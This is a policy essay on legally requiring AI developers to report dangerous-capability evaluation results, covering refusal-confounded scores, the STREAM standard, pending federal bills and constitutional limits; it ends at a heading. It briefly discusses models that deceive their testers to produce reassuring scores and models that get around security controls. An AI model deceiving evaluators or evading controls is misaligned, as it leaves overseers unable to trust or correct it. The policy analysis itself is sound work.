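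The team calls these limits arbitrary, and the numbers are rough. With 39 requests, 50% is about 20 and 10–15% is four to six, a gap too wide to be explained by chance. But GPT-4o had worded the requests itself, which may have made it more willing to answer them. The study also didn't try to break the refusals, so it measures how the models treat an attacker who doesn't try very hard. None of this weakens the main point about what can be inferred from one column without the other.

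The proxy has become less reliable, which probably strengthens the case for disclosure. It worked because models answered multiple-choice questions without refusing. GPT-6.2 Astra refused 16 of the 60 questions in OpenAI's biology test, so an outsider using the same method would get a result that mixes the model's capability with its refusals. SecureBio could separate the model from its safeguards only because OpenAI supplied the variants.

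One objection is that a developer needs only one good argument that its model is safe, so if the model can't help make a weapon, there is no need to test whether it refuses to. Bowen and colleagues reply that the refusal results are useful for planning, since later models will rely on similar safeguards. That is a good reason to run the test but a weaker one for reporting the results, because a developer could plan in private. A regulator has its own reason to want the results, since it may have to decide quickly about the next model.

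Making a version without safeguards also creates a target for theft. Bowen and colleagues think restricted access can manage this risk, and most developers with serious biology tests need such a version anyway. They concede that their proposal mainly addresses misuse. A model that deceives its testers could produce reassuring scores in both columns, so a duty to report only those columns would not reveal the deception.

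They recommend mandatory disclosure to approved government bodies. A company would give its full methods and results in confidence to an agency such as an AI safety institute, which would write a public summary. At a minimum, the public would learn whether the model had crossed each risk threshold. Government testers would also get access to a version of the model without safeguards. The European code now requires a comparison of this kind from its signatories, but American law does not.

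### When a full duty would apply

No current law or bill contains a full reporting duty, though together they contain most of its parts. The hardest choice is what should trigger the duty. Release is an easy trigger to enforce because everyone can see it, but it misses models that stay inside the company. Triggering the duty on internal use would cover those models, and METR's advice to test before widespread internal use suggests where to set the threshold. The duty would then need a definition of "use" that distinguishes a few researchers experimenting with a checkpoint from a thousand engineers writing code with it.

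A training trigger comes even earlier, before there are any results to report. A developer could only tell the regulator that it planned a training run, how big the run would be, and which tests it intended to do. The Commerce Department's abandoned 2024 rule would have required notice of planned runs. Without notice, officials might not know that a model like Anthropic's Model 4 existed until somebody mentioned it.

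Computing power is the obvious milestone during training, but a developer can add a lot of capability afterwards with fine-tuning and better tools. Developers already test interim checkpoints, as OpenAI did with Astra's protein test. A duty could therefore require a short report when a checkpoint first reaches a risk threshold or when the developer can no longer rule that out. Under that rule, OpenAI would have had to tell the government about Astra's cyber results in early August, whether or not it wanted to announce them.

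A sensible reporting duty would probably use all three triggers and require more at each: a notice before training, results before wide internal use, and the complete report before release. The drawback is that regulators would hold the industry's training plans, which are among its most valuable secrets, and would receive notices about many training runs that never produce a useful model.

### Null results, failed tests and signatures

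Regulators need null results, which are results showing no dangerous capability, because otherwise they can't tell a model that passed from one that nobody tested. They also need the results of every run of a test, because a developer could otherwise report only the most favorable one. If a model passes by scoring below a threshold, and its true average is exactly at that threshold, each run has an even chance of passing. A developer that runs the test five times then has a 97% chance of getting at least one passing score (1 − 0.5^5), and could truthfully report only that score.

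Failed tests are harder to handle. Developers discard tests for good reasons, such as the variable name that revealed the answer in Astra's protein test, and nobody wants a full write-up of each. A log would be enough, with one line for every evaluation that bears on a listed risk, giving the date, the version tested, the result if there was one, and the reason for dropping it. The regulator could then ask about anything that looked odd. This would fix the main weakness in the European system, where the AI Office can demand a missing score but may not know that there was a test.

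A regulator needs the report early enough to read it before the model is released. SecureBio took 18 days from first getting access to GPT-6.2 Astra to deliver its final report, so a regulator that gets the results on release day cannot influence the release. The European code can allow the full report to arrive after release. A stricter duty would require it some weeks before release, with a separate notice within days for an alarming result.

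Developers would also have to update their reports, because a score can become wrong even if the model doesn't change. Someone may find a better way to elicit the model's abilities, or find an error in the original run, as OpenAI did when it lowered one of SecureBio's results for Astra. Developers would have to keep the logs too, so that someone could recalculate the scores. Restoring the record-keeping clause that New York's legislature dropped would be the simplest improvement to any of the state laws.

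The last part is a signed statement from a named executive that the report is accurate and that the log lists every relevant test. Under SB 53, a developer can often stay silent about a bad result without making a false statement. If an executive had to sign, leaving out a relevant test would make the signed statement false, and any employee who knew about the test could prove it.

The proposed *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* would require developers to disclose much more than results. According to LegisTrack's summary (2025), the Department of Energy would run its own evaluation programme, and developers would have to hand over internal materials such as code, training data and model weights. The government could then check the results itself, but it would also hold copies of the materials thieves most want to steal.

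### What makes a result interpretable

A regulator could receive every score and still be unable to tell what the scores mean. McCaslin and colleagues wrote the STREAM reporting standard to address this problem, after consulting 23 experts from government, universities, civil society and AI companies. The standard covers benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a scoring rule. It is used to grade how well a developer reports a test, not the quality of the test itself.

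STREAM's criteria fall into six groups:

- **Threat:** what danger the test relates to, what score would count for or against it, and a sample question with the model's response.
- **Construction:** how many questions there are, what type, who wrote the grading rules, and how well the graders agree with each other or with people.
- **Elicitation:** the exact version tested, the safeguards that were on, and the methods used to get the best performance.
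- **Performance:** average or best scores, the number of runs, the uncertainty, and results under other conditions.
- **Baseline:** how people did on the same test, who they were and how the testers recruited them, or a reason for having no human comparison.
- **Interpretation:** the conclusion, what would overturn it, what the developer expects of its next models, how long staff had to consider the results before release, and any notable disagreement among them.

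The last group also asks whether the developer registered its conditions for changing its mind before the test.

Meta's report on Llama 3.1 405B shows how far a public statement can fall short. Bowen and colleagues found that Meta's whole disclosure on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks was one sentence: "We have not detected a meaningful uplift in malicious actor abilities" using the model. It doesn't specify the test, the version, the safeguards, the score, or what would have counted as meaningful. A version that tried to meet STREAM might look like this, with invented details and figures:

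> We tested whether the model could help someone with a biology degree fix failed laboratory steps in growing a known virus. Four virologists wrote 120 short-answer questions, and two others checked the answer key. An appendix gives one question and the model's response. Our experts, 20 virologists from university laboratories, scored 40%. We paid them for correct answers and gave them web search and an hour for every ten questions. Before testing the model, we decided that an average below 40% would count as evidence against this ability, but we did not register that decision. Our previous model, unmodified, graded the answers against the key and agreed with a virologist on 94% of a sample of 200. The release version averaged 12%, mostly because it refused to answer. A version that we trained not to refuse averaged 31% over five runs with web search and up to ten rewordings of each question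 (95% interval 23–39%, best run 34%), and 27% without search. We conclude that the model is less useful than an expert. An average above 40% with better prompting would change our minds, and we expect our next model to score that high. Staff had nine days to review the results before release. One of six reviewers thought the margin too small to rely on.

Meta's sentence would fit both this result and a score of 2%. A regulator who reads the longer version learns that the model came close to the threshold, that the low public score depends on refusals, and that the next model will probably cross the threshold. The longer version is only about 200 words, so length doesn't justify omitting these findings.

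Some details could be dangerous to publish, especially sample questions. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that the developer leave these out of the public report, give them to an independent body such as an AI safety institute, and print a statement from that body. If developers had a duty to report to a regulator, the regulator could play this role.

STREAM's criteria apply to the tests that appear in a report, and none requires a log of all the tests the developer ran. A company could score full marks for one well-documented benchmark while omitting four others. A legislature that wants to use STREAM would have to write the log requirement into the law itself.

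### Three federal proposals

In 2026, three proposals for a federal reporting duty reached members of Congress. The most comprehensive, the *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925; U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), followed months of negotiation between Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. Representative Moran introduced the much narrower *AI Incident Reporting Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). Anthropic wrote the third, the draft AEGIS Act, and circulated it privately until Politico published it on October 16.

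| Proposal | What triggers a report | Who gets it | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Deployment; internal use; a safety incident | The public for deployment reports, the Commerce Department for the rest | At or before deployment; every three months for internal use; 72 hours for incidents |
| AI Incident Reporting Act | Discovery of a listed capability, behaviour or near miss | The Commerce Department, in confidence | 7 days, or sooner if serious harm is imminent |
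| Draft AEGIS Act | A new model; a safety incident; an outside evaluator's finding of imminent risk | The public for new models, the Commerce Department for the rest | 72 hours for the evaluator's finding |

### The FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act's reporting rules closely follow those in California's SB 53, with some improvements. SB 53 requires summaries of a developer's risk assessments and their results. The federal bill requires information on "each assessment" and "the results of each such assessment", but the next paragraph calls this material "summaries", so a company could argue that summaries are enough. If the developer redacts its public report, it must send a complete copy to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. That copy includes the redacted passages, but not any results the developer left out of the report.

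The bill also covers some companies that California's main duties don't. It counts a developer as large if it had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the previous three years, so a well-funded startup with few customers could qualify. Every three months, large developers must send the Under Secretary a summary of "an assessment" of the risks from internal use. Unlike California's "any assessment", this wording seems to imply that an assessment exists. The Under Secretary must also review the summaries.

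The bill does not require developers to list null or abandoned tests, and the transparency report covers only assessments that a developer made under its own framework. But the Under Secretary must set minimum requirements for those frameworks within 180 days and may prescribe the format of reports. An Under Secretary who read these powers broadly could probably require tests of particular risks and details similar to those in STREAM. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* calls the rulemaking authority "narrow", which developers could cite if they challenged such requirements in court.

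The bill's registration clause is the closest it comes to requiring notice before training. A large developer may not develop a frontier model without a current disclosure statement on file. The statement covers ownership, addresses and contacts, and the company renews it annually. From it, the government can learn who is building frontier models, but not which models they are building, when, or how large the models are.

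The bill also requires signatures from licensed outside verifiers for the largest companies, who must certify that the verifiers' own reports are accurate and omit nothing material. The developer does not have to sign, and only has to avoid knowingly false or misleading statements in its transparency report. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation, so withholding a report for a year could bring a penalty of up to $365 million.

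### The AI Incident Reporting Act

The AI Incident Reporting Act covers capabilities as well as events. A developer would have seven days to report once it knows, or reasonably believes, that its model could materially help with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons, or with serious cyberattacks. It would also have to report a model that shows, unprompted, that it can materially speed up AI research, if the developer believes this could have serious security implications. SB 53 mostly leaves out this AI research risk.

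The seven-day deadline is longer than the 72 hours the FRONTIER Act allows for incidents, but this duty covers capabilities that have not yet harmed anyone, and it doesn't depend on release. It would probably have led to a report on Astra's biology capabilities, since OpenAI treated the model as High. A cyber report is less certain, because OpenAI wrote in August only that it could not rule out Critical capability, which is not quite the same as reasonably believing the model had it. The bill sets a lower bar than OpenAI's Critical level, so its cyber clause may well have applied anyway, but an evasive developer could interpret the same test result differently from a cautious one.

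The bill would also apply only to models that the Commerce Department has designated. A general threshold can cover unreleased models automatically, but if the department designates models by name, it will have trouble designating those it doesn't know about.

Null results never trigger a report, so the absence of a report could mean that the model is harmless or that nobody tested it. Developers must report behaviour such as deceiving evaluators unless it appeared only in a test designed to elicit it, before production use, and doesn't indicate how the model would behave in deployment. That last condition makes the exclusion narrower than California's, and it also leaves the developer to decide what the behaviour indicates.

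Congress would also hear about these reports, within 48 hours if serious harm is imminent. In return for candour, the bill would stop governments from using the information to regulate the developer or take enforcement action against it. They could still use it to enforce the reporting duty itself and to respond to or prevent a risk to public safety or national security, though it is unclear where preventing a risk ends and regulating a developer begins.

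### Anthropic's draft

Anthropic's draft bill would require developers to test for serious risks, publish their safety plans and reports on new models, and report major incidents to the Commerce Department, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). In *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, the commentator thezvi describes it as stronger than the FRONTIER Act on transparency and weaker on enforcement. Most of the argument has been about enforcement, which matters for reporting because supporters of a reporting duty want governments to act on what they learn.

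Under the FRONTIER Act, the commerce secretary could suspend a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk with a provisional 45-day order. Under Anthropic's draft, Commerce would have to persuade a federal court to block the model. Hashim (2026) reports in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the court would decide every question without deferring to Commerce or the outside evaluators, and would have to weigh the harm that blocking the model would do to the developer and its users. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, objected that the draft doesn't tell the court to weigh the harm of leaving the model alone. He called himself "viscerally angry" and argued that the draft would probably make a court order harder to get than it is now.

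Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" and more than other frontier labs had done. He thought it was better than the FRONTIER Act on auditors' access to information but weaker overall, mainly on the emergency power to shut down models and on rulemaking, where it gives Commerce almost no power. He also said that someone who takes safety seriously might want to limit both powers if they didn't trust the president to use them fairly. Anthropic has reason to worry about this, since the government forced it to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks in June, as CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* notes.

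Distrust of the president is a fair argument for involving a judge, but a worse one for denying Commerce the power to write rules. Testing methods change every few months, so a reporting duty that only Congress can update will soon require companies to report the wrong things.

### What companies would get in exchange

OpenAI has also asked for mandatory rules. In September its chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, urged Congress to act before it adjourned. The company's requests include common testing protocols, independent assessment, incident reporting, alignment tests that a model must pass before deployment, and prompt written notice when a model gets around security controls (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*). None of the requests would give a regulator the full results of a company's internal tests, but common protocols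 would make those results comparable if another law required companies to report them.

Lehane also backed four California bills under a strategy that OpenAI calls "reverse federalism", in which states build a national baseline that Congress later writes into federal law. Companies have an interest in the federal step because one federal law can replace several state laws, and technology groups argue that differing state rules are a burden. Anthropic (2025) made a similar point when it endorsed SB 53, preferring federal rules to a "patchwork".

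Both the FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft would override state laws on transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Trahan's office says the laws the FRONTIER Act would override include SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois SB 315. The AI Incident Reporting Act has no clause overriding such laws, but it exempts the reports from state disclosure laws.

This interest doesn't make the proposals bad. One federal office that receives complete reports could easily be more useful than three state offices that receive summaries. But New York's new office may consider adding reporting requirements by rule, which is currently the easiest route to a fuller duty in the United States. The FRONTIER Act's override would probably close that route and offer the Under Secretary's rulemaking in its place, while the override in Anthropic's draft would close it and offer very little.

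After several days of criticism, Anthropic promised to rewrite part of its draft AI safety bill. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, admitted the wording on state law was "not precise enough". According to thezvi in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Cimino still wants a common federal standard for publicly disclosing testing but would let states help set standards for independent evaluators.

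None of the three proposals was close to becoming law that autumn. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows that the bill was referred to two House committees on July 23 and that no action had followed as of early September. That month Semafor reported that the only bill with a chance before 2027 was a different one, which Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune were still drafting. Its text was not public, but Cruz said it concerned catastrophic biological or nuclear threats, so it might not cover cyberattacks and loss of control. Congress then left for the midterm elections. On November 5 Baker Botts still counted Anthropic's draft as one of several competing proposals.

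## The case for voluntary or narrow disclosure

While the federal bills were pending in Congress, the Trump administration asked companies for promises instead. On September 29, 2026, the president and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. People who want disclosure to stay voluntary, or to cover little more than incidents, argue that the tests are too immature to write into law and that reporting takes staff away from safety work. They also argue that governments will leak or misuse what they collect, and that the Constitution limits what a government can make companies reveal.

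### The White House Accord

Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes the accord's four layers of controls. First, companies promise to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment (whether the models behave as intended) during training and deployment, particularly in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. They also promise to ensure that models don't hack into systems in unintended ways. Second, an internal team checks that the monitoring works. Third, an independent outside auditor or evaluator checks it again. Fourth, an independent committee of the company's board receives reports from both and makes sure the problems get fixed.

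These terms require reports only to company boards, so a company could keep every promise without giving any test results to a government or the public. The accord names no common auditor or testing method, so companies can choose both. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to develop standards and left open the possibility that governments would later write these measures into law. According to Yeni Safak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs*, they also committed to the controls whether or not that happens.

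Nobody can sue a company for breaking the accord. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that Trump called it "morally binding" and said he was considering a ten-member committee to oversee AI safety, but didn't name any members or explain how it would work. California could enforce parts of the accord indirectly. SB 53 requires large developers to follow their published frameworks, including any promise of an outside auditor they write into them. A developer that falsely claimed to have an auditor might also violate the act's ban on misleading statements about how it manages catastrophic risk.

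A voluntary agreement can attract companies that refuse stricter terms. Meta signed the accord, although it had declined to sign the European code. But Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the White House meeting without signing the accord, even though Microsoft did sign the European code.

By mid-October one signatory, Anthropic, was already asking for more than the accord, with a draft bill that would make testing and public reports on new models legal duties. In November, SecureBio tested GPT-6.2 Astra before its release, roughly as the accord's third layer promises. Its report is not evidence that the accord changed anything, because SecureBio had also tested the original Astra before the accord existed.

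### Writing immature tests into law

One argument for voluntary or narrow disclosure is that the science of testing is immature. Even AISI, which wants more testing, considered it too young to certify a model as safe. Astra's biology score depended heavily on how OpenAI counted refusals, and another test gave away part of the answer. If a statute had named those tests and set pass marks for them, developers would have had to keep using them until the legislature amended it.

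Suppose Congress had passed a law in 2024 requiring every developer to report its models' scores on WMDP-Chem, the chemistry questions that Bowen and colleagues used. Models now refuse many more questions of this kind, so the required score might measure refusals as much as knowledge. Developers would also have had two years to train their models towards a score with legal consequences.

This is a good argument against naming tests in a statute, which none of the laws in force does, but a poor one against requiring developers to report the tests they chose to run. If a test is unreliable, officials have more reason to see how the developer ran it. A low score, for example, is much less misleading when it is reported with the number of times the model refused to answer. A company that bases a release decision on a test also has little basis for claiming that the result is too immature to disclose.

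The objection is stronger against rules on the form of a report. The FRONTIER Act would let officials prescribe a format, and a form with a box for "percentage correct" would suit multiple-choice tests far better than a month-long laboratory study or an open-ended cyberattack. Developers might then run more tests that fit the form. Officials could reduce this problem by requiring developers to describe each method and letting them choose the measure, though companies would then be harder to compare.

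### Cost and staff time

Burden is also the main complaint in Trump's December 2025 order against state AI laws. Industry groups made a similar complaint in June 2026 about the Great American AI Act, an earlier draft by Obernolte and Trahan. The draft would have required companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish frameworks and safety reports and to hire an independent verification organisation, a private auditor licensed by the government. Patrick Hedger of the technology trade group NetChoice objected that the auditing and data-sharing rules "could risk entrepreneurs' trade secrets and private records", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). Republicans in Congress said regulation could undermine innovation, Cybersecurity Dive reports.

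Neither account of these objections includes a cost estimate, so the figures here are hypothetical. If a full report takes ten specialists a month each, and each specialist costs the company $600,000 a year, the report costs $500,000. That is 0.1% of annual revenue for a company that only just meets the $500 million threshold. Such a company could pay even ten times that amount.

Staff time is a more serious problem. Few people know how to test whether a model can help someone make biological weapons, and they are probably busiest in the weeks before a release, which is when a regulator would want the report. Formatting results for the regulator takes time away from improving elicitation and fixing safeguards.

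But many of these people already have to write such reports, because Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI have all promised to send Model Reports to the AI Office under the European code. Sending a copy to an American regulator would add little work. A duty would add much more if it also covered abandoned tests and models that never reach the market, since the European code requires less on those. Logging every informal test a researcher runs on a checkpoint would be a nuisance, so a sensible duty would limit the log to tests that bear on a listed risk.

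Reporting does hurt small developers most in principle, because a report takes about as much work at a company with $600 million in revenue as at one with $60 billion. But the laws mostly leave small developers out. The draft's main duties would have applied to Hedger's "entrepreneurs" only if they had more than $500 million in revenue. The FRONTIER Act would reach companies with much lower revenue, but only those that spend so much on AI development that they can afford to write up their tests.

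Companies have a legitimate complaint about duplication. From January 2027, a large developer could owe a Model Report to the EU and internal-use summaries to three state agencies, possibly on different schedules. That is a good reason for regulators to accept a common report, but a weak reason to have no report at all.

### Theft and misuse by government

A complete set of evaluation reports would be very useful to a thief. It would show which models are most worth stealing, which safeguards are weakest and, if the reports included full logs, which prompts get past those safeguards. An agency that held every developer's reports would be a better target than any one developer. California's legislature exempted the internal-use summaries from the state's public records law because of this danger.

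The danger of the store depends on what officials collect. They need to know that Astra can break into a web browser, how many attempts it took and what tools it had, but they don't need the exploit. OpenAI's own account left out the exploit and still made clear what the model could do. Developers could keep the raw logs on their own systems, under a duty to preserve them, and let officials inspect them there. The theft argument is much harder to answer when a bill would have officials collect model weights, as the proposed Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would.

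Officials could also misuse the reports. Almost every frontier model has at least one alarming test result, so an administration that wanted to punish a company could usually find a pretext in its reports. If the reports were confidential, outsiders couldn't easily check whether a rival's results were worse. The forced suspension of Anthropic's models in June makes this a practical concern.

That suspension happened without any federal reporting duty, though, so keeping test results from the government evidently doesn't prevent such orders. A complete record might help a company challenge one, since a judge could compare its results with its competitors'. Congress could also restrict how officials use the reports, as the AI Incident Reporting Act would. But a restriction strong enough to keep officials from using the reports as pretexts could also keep them from acting on a result when they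 should.

### When a reporting duty compels speech

The First Amendment restricts laws that force people to speak as well as laws that silence them. American courts apply three main levels of scrutiny to such laws:

- **Strict scrutiny** applies when the government makes someone express a particular message. The government must show that the law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, and it usually loses.
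- **Intermediate scrutiny** applies to much commercial speech, which is roughly speech about products and transactions. Under *Central Hudson*, a 1980 Supreme Court case, the law must directly advance a substantial interest and be no more extensive than necessary.
- **The *Zauderer* test**, from a 1985 case, is easier still. It covers purely factual and uncontroversial disclosures that are not unjustified or unduly burdensome.

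*X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024) is the precedent that should most worry supporters of a reporting duty. California had required large social media companies to report to the state whether and how they defined hate speech, extremism, disinformation and similar categories. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, held that these reports were not commercial speech because they required companies to take an implicit position on how to moderate controversial content. It therefore applied strict scrutiny and sided with X. In *NetChoice v. Bonta*, also decided in 2024, the court rejected California's argument that the First Amendment didn't apply to a confidential report to the government, and again applied strict scrutiny.

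A confidential evaluation report would therefore not be exempt, but unlike both sets of reports, it would not require opinions on political questions. In *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America v. Stolfi* (2025), the Ninth Circuit explained that both earlier rulings depended on companies having to give subjective opinions on such questions, including what content harms children. The court upheld an Oregon law that makes drug companies report their costs, profits and reasons for certain price increases. It noted that agencies routinely collect factual reports, including reports of injuries from medical devices. Two of the three judges thought that strict scrutiny should apply to a reporting requirement only if it compels a political or ideological statement, but they didn't adopt that as a rule because the Oregon law survived intermediate scrutiny anyway.

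Other appeals courts have been more lenient. *Full Value Advisors v. SEC* (2011), which *Stolfi* discusses, is the closest case to a requirement to report evaluations confidentially. Investment managers had to report their holdings to the Securities and Exchange Commission every quarter. The appeals court in Washington, D.C. considered only the duty to report to the commission, not publication, and upheld it under a test close to the most lenient one in constitutional law.

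On November 9, 2026, the Ninth Circuit distinguished facts from predictions in *Chamber of Commerce v. Sanchez*, a challenge to two California climate laws. By two votes to one, it let the state require large companies to report emissions from their own operations and the energy they buy. According to National Law Review's *Ninth Circuit Limits California Climate Disclosure Laws* (2026), the court found the state probably could not make them report the emissions of their suppliers and customers. It found the same for reports on the financial risks of climate change, because these required predictive and subjective judgements.

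For AI, the decision favours a duty to report results over the summaries that the states now require. "The model answered 38 of 60 questions correctly" is a fact about the company's own model, whereas an assessment of catastrophic risk is a prediction. SB 53 requires large developers to publish summaries of these assessments, and a company could argue that they are much like climate-risk reports. California could reasonably answer that whether a model can help someone make a nerve agent is not an ideological question, and that the assessment concerns the developer's own product. But the state would have less to defend if it asked only for scores and methods. Requiring a company to explain why it considers a risk acceptable, as the European code does, would be legally riskier in the United States.

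Reports on models that stay inside the company are harder to classify. Courts treat a disclosure as commercial speech largely because it informs people who might buy or invest, and *Stolfi* concerned drugs already on sale. Customers can't buy an unreleased model or read a confidential report about it. If a court applied strict scrutiny, the hardest test, to every report that isn't commercial speech, a purely factual report on internal use could be subject to it, even though a confidential report is less intrusive than a public one. The government might still win, because preventing mass deaths is plainly a compelling interest and a confidential report is a fairly narrow way to pursue it.

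The Supreme Court may soon change these rules. The drug companies' association, PhRMA, has asked it to review *Stolfi*, now called *PhRMA v. O'Day*. In its petition, PhRMA (2026) objects that the Ninth Circuit accepted Oregon's interest in correcting "information asymmetries" as enough to sustain the law. On June 22 the Court asked the federal government for its views, which Morgan (2026), a lawyer at the Washington Legal Foundation, considers a sign of interest. Morgan cites an estimate that the Court takes 70–75% of the cases in which it makes such a request. The petition is pending (SCOTUSblog, *PhRMA v. O'Day*). A broad ruling for PhRMA would threaten state and federal AI reporting duties.

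### Trade secrets as property

The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay when it takes private property for public use. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that such property can include trade secrets. To sell its pesticides, Monsanto had to give the Environmental Protection Agency health and safety data, and it objected when the agency gained the power to publish the data and use them to assess competitors' products.

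The Court's answer depended on the law in force when Monsanto submitted the data. Between 1972 and 1978 the statute guaranteed confidentiality for trade secrets, so publishing trade secrets submitted in those years could be a taking that required compensation. After 1978 the statute specified in advance how the agency could use and disclose companies' data. A company that chose to submit data on those terms, in exchange for permission to sell its product, could not reasonably expect any further secrecy.

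*Monsanto* is thus a much greater obstacle to publication than to confidential reporting, because the agency's possession of the data was not the problem in that case. A regulator could hold a developer's elicitation methods without destroying their value, but it might owe compensation if it promised secrecy and then published them or used them to help a rival. A duty that applies only to future models is also safer than a retroactive one, because developers will know the terms before they do the work.

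xAI's challenge to California's training-data law, AB 2013, concerns disclosure to the public. Since January 1, 2026, developers of generative AI available to Californians have had to post a "high-level summary" of their training data on their websites. It covers 12 topics, including the sources of the data, the number of data points, and whether the developer bought or licensed them. xAI told the court that the law would "eviscerate" trade-secret protection, according to Bloomberg Law's *xAI Moves to Block California Law Over AI Training Data Sharing* (2026). It argued that the law takes its property without compensation, compels speech and is too vague.

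In early March, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law while the case continues. He treated the summaries as commercial speech because they help customers choose between models, and he applied intermediate scrutiny. He found that xAI had "a distinct possibility" of winning on this point but had not shown that it was likely to, in a passage reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026). He accepted that training datasets could be trade secrets but found xAI's claims "generalized" and "abstract", as Mondaq's *When Courts Become The Regulator* reports. xAI had not shown how its datasets differed from its competitors' in ways that deserved protection. OpenAI and Anthropic had already posted their own summaries.

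xAI appealed, and a Ninth Circuit panel heard the case on November 18. The judges appeared skeptical of xAI's position and cited the drug-pricing and climate decisions, according to Atkins (2026), in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*. The court had published no decision by November 28, Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, notes.

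Supporters of AB 2013 say companies have raised the trade-secret complaint before. Whitmer and Rashkovich (2026), in *What Data Was Your AI Trained On?*, compare the law's training-data summaries to an ingredient label and point out that food, drug and car companies all fought disclosure rules that later made their products safer. This history is a good reason to distrust sweeping claims like xAI's, but it doesn't settle whether a particular detail is a valuable secret. A full evaluation report could also contain far more sensitive details than a list of data sources.

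If xAI won its challenge to AB 2013, the ruling would threaten public transparency reports more than confidential ones. Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI’s Challenge to California’s AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, argues that xAI's free-speech argument could call SB 53 and the RAISE Act into question, along with disclosure rules in finance, health and the environment. SB 53 is less vulnerable to xAI's property argument, because developers can redact trade secrets from what they publish. Sokhansanj calls this a "safety valve", though it may also weaken transparency.

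Legislators who want officials to be able to publish a confidential result in an emergency could follow Oregon's drug-pricing law, which keeps trade secrets off the state's website unless the public interest requires disclosure. Companies had claimed more than 10,500 secrets by December 2023, according to PhRMA, and the state had published none of them. All three judges in *Stolfi* rejected PhRMA's claim that any use of the exception would be an unconstitutional taking. The dissenting judge would have struck down part of the reporting duty but agreed on this point, because Oregon's trade-secret laws had long contained such an exception and so companies could not reasonably have expected absolute secrecy. A company could still sue over a particular publication, and PhRMA has asked the Supreme Court to review the takings ruling as well.

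## The case for independent checking and a capable regulator

Supporters of a full reporting duty and supporters of voluntary disclosure disagree mainly about how much a developer should hand over. Other critics think even a complete report is weak evidence unless someone outside the company can check it and has the power to act on it, and the Volkswagen case supports this view.

California's advisers took this view before SB 53 passed. Governor Gavin Newsom's veto of an earlier safety bill, SB 1047, led to a working group on frontier models, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), the group notes that tobacco companies' own research confirmed the harm from smoking while the companies paid for public statements that stressed uncertainty. It also argues that independent assessment of what energy companies knew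 about climate change could have helped governments decide earlier. The group doesn't claim that AI companies have the same motives, and both cases support disclosure as much as checking. A better argument for checking is that the company that writes the report also profits from the release.

### Two views of SB 53

The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) uses the working group's findings to criticize SB 53, the law that followed them. In *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard*, ARI calls the act a good first step for transparency but objects that nobody systematically checks whether companies keep their commitments. The attorney general has to rely on press reports, whistleblowers and suspicion. The act also sets no minimum for the commitments, so a company could write that it does essentially nothing about catastrophic risk because it considers the risk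 unimportant. If a company finds a serious risk in a model that customers are already using, the act doesn't require it to reduce that risk.

This last point is slightly too strong, because a promise in the company's own framework to fix such a risk is binding until the company withdraws it.

ARI also objects that no agency can update the duties. This matters mainly for federal law, because Congress can take years to change a law that everyone agrees is out of date, while California's legislature passes hundreds of bills a year and can probably amend its law when it needs to. ARI preferred New York's RAISE Act, which then required reasonable safeguards and barred the release of models that posed unreasonable catastrophic risks. New York has since replaced that text with one close to California's.

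In *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) write that rules written too early may entrench bad policy, while rules written too late leave people exposed. They argue that SB 53 eases this dilemma because it makes companies disclose evidence that legislators can use for later rules. They call the law a first step and want California to strengthen its supply of evaluators and get enough information about serious incidents.

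The report lists its contributors' later affiliations. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who also co-led the California working group, is now at Anthropic. Dean Ball, one of the advisers, is at OpenAI, Michael Chen is at California's Office of Emergency Services, and two other authors are at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving. Conrad Stosz works for Transluce, which evaluates OpenAI's models and would presumably gain from more outside checking. These affiliations don't refute the argument, but the law covers both Anthropic and OpenAI.

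Both sides want verification eventually, but they disagree about whether it can wait. Singer and colleagues write that the approach empowers government bodies to verify what companies claim, but SB 53 gives California's officials no procedure for requesting the assessment behind a summary. If nobody checks the summaries, the evidence for the next law will be what companies report about themselves.

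### How a check would work

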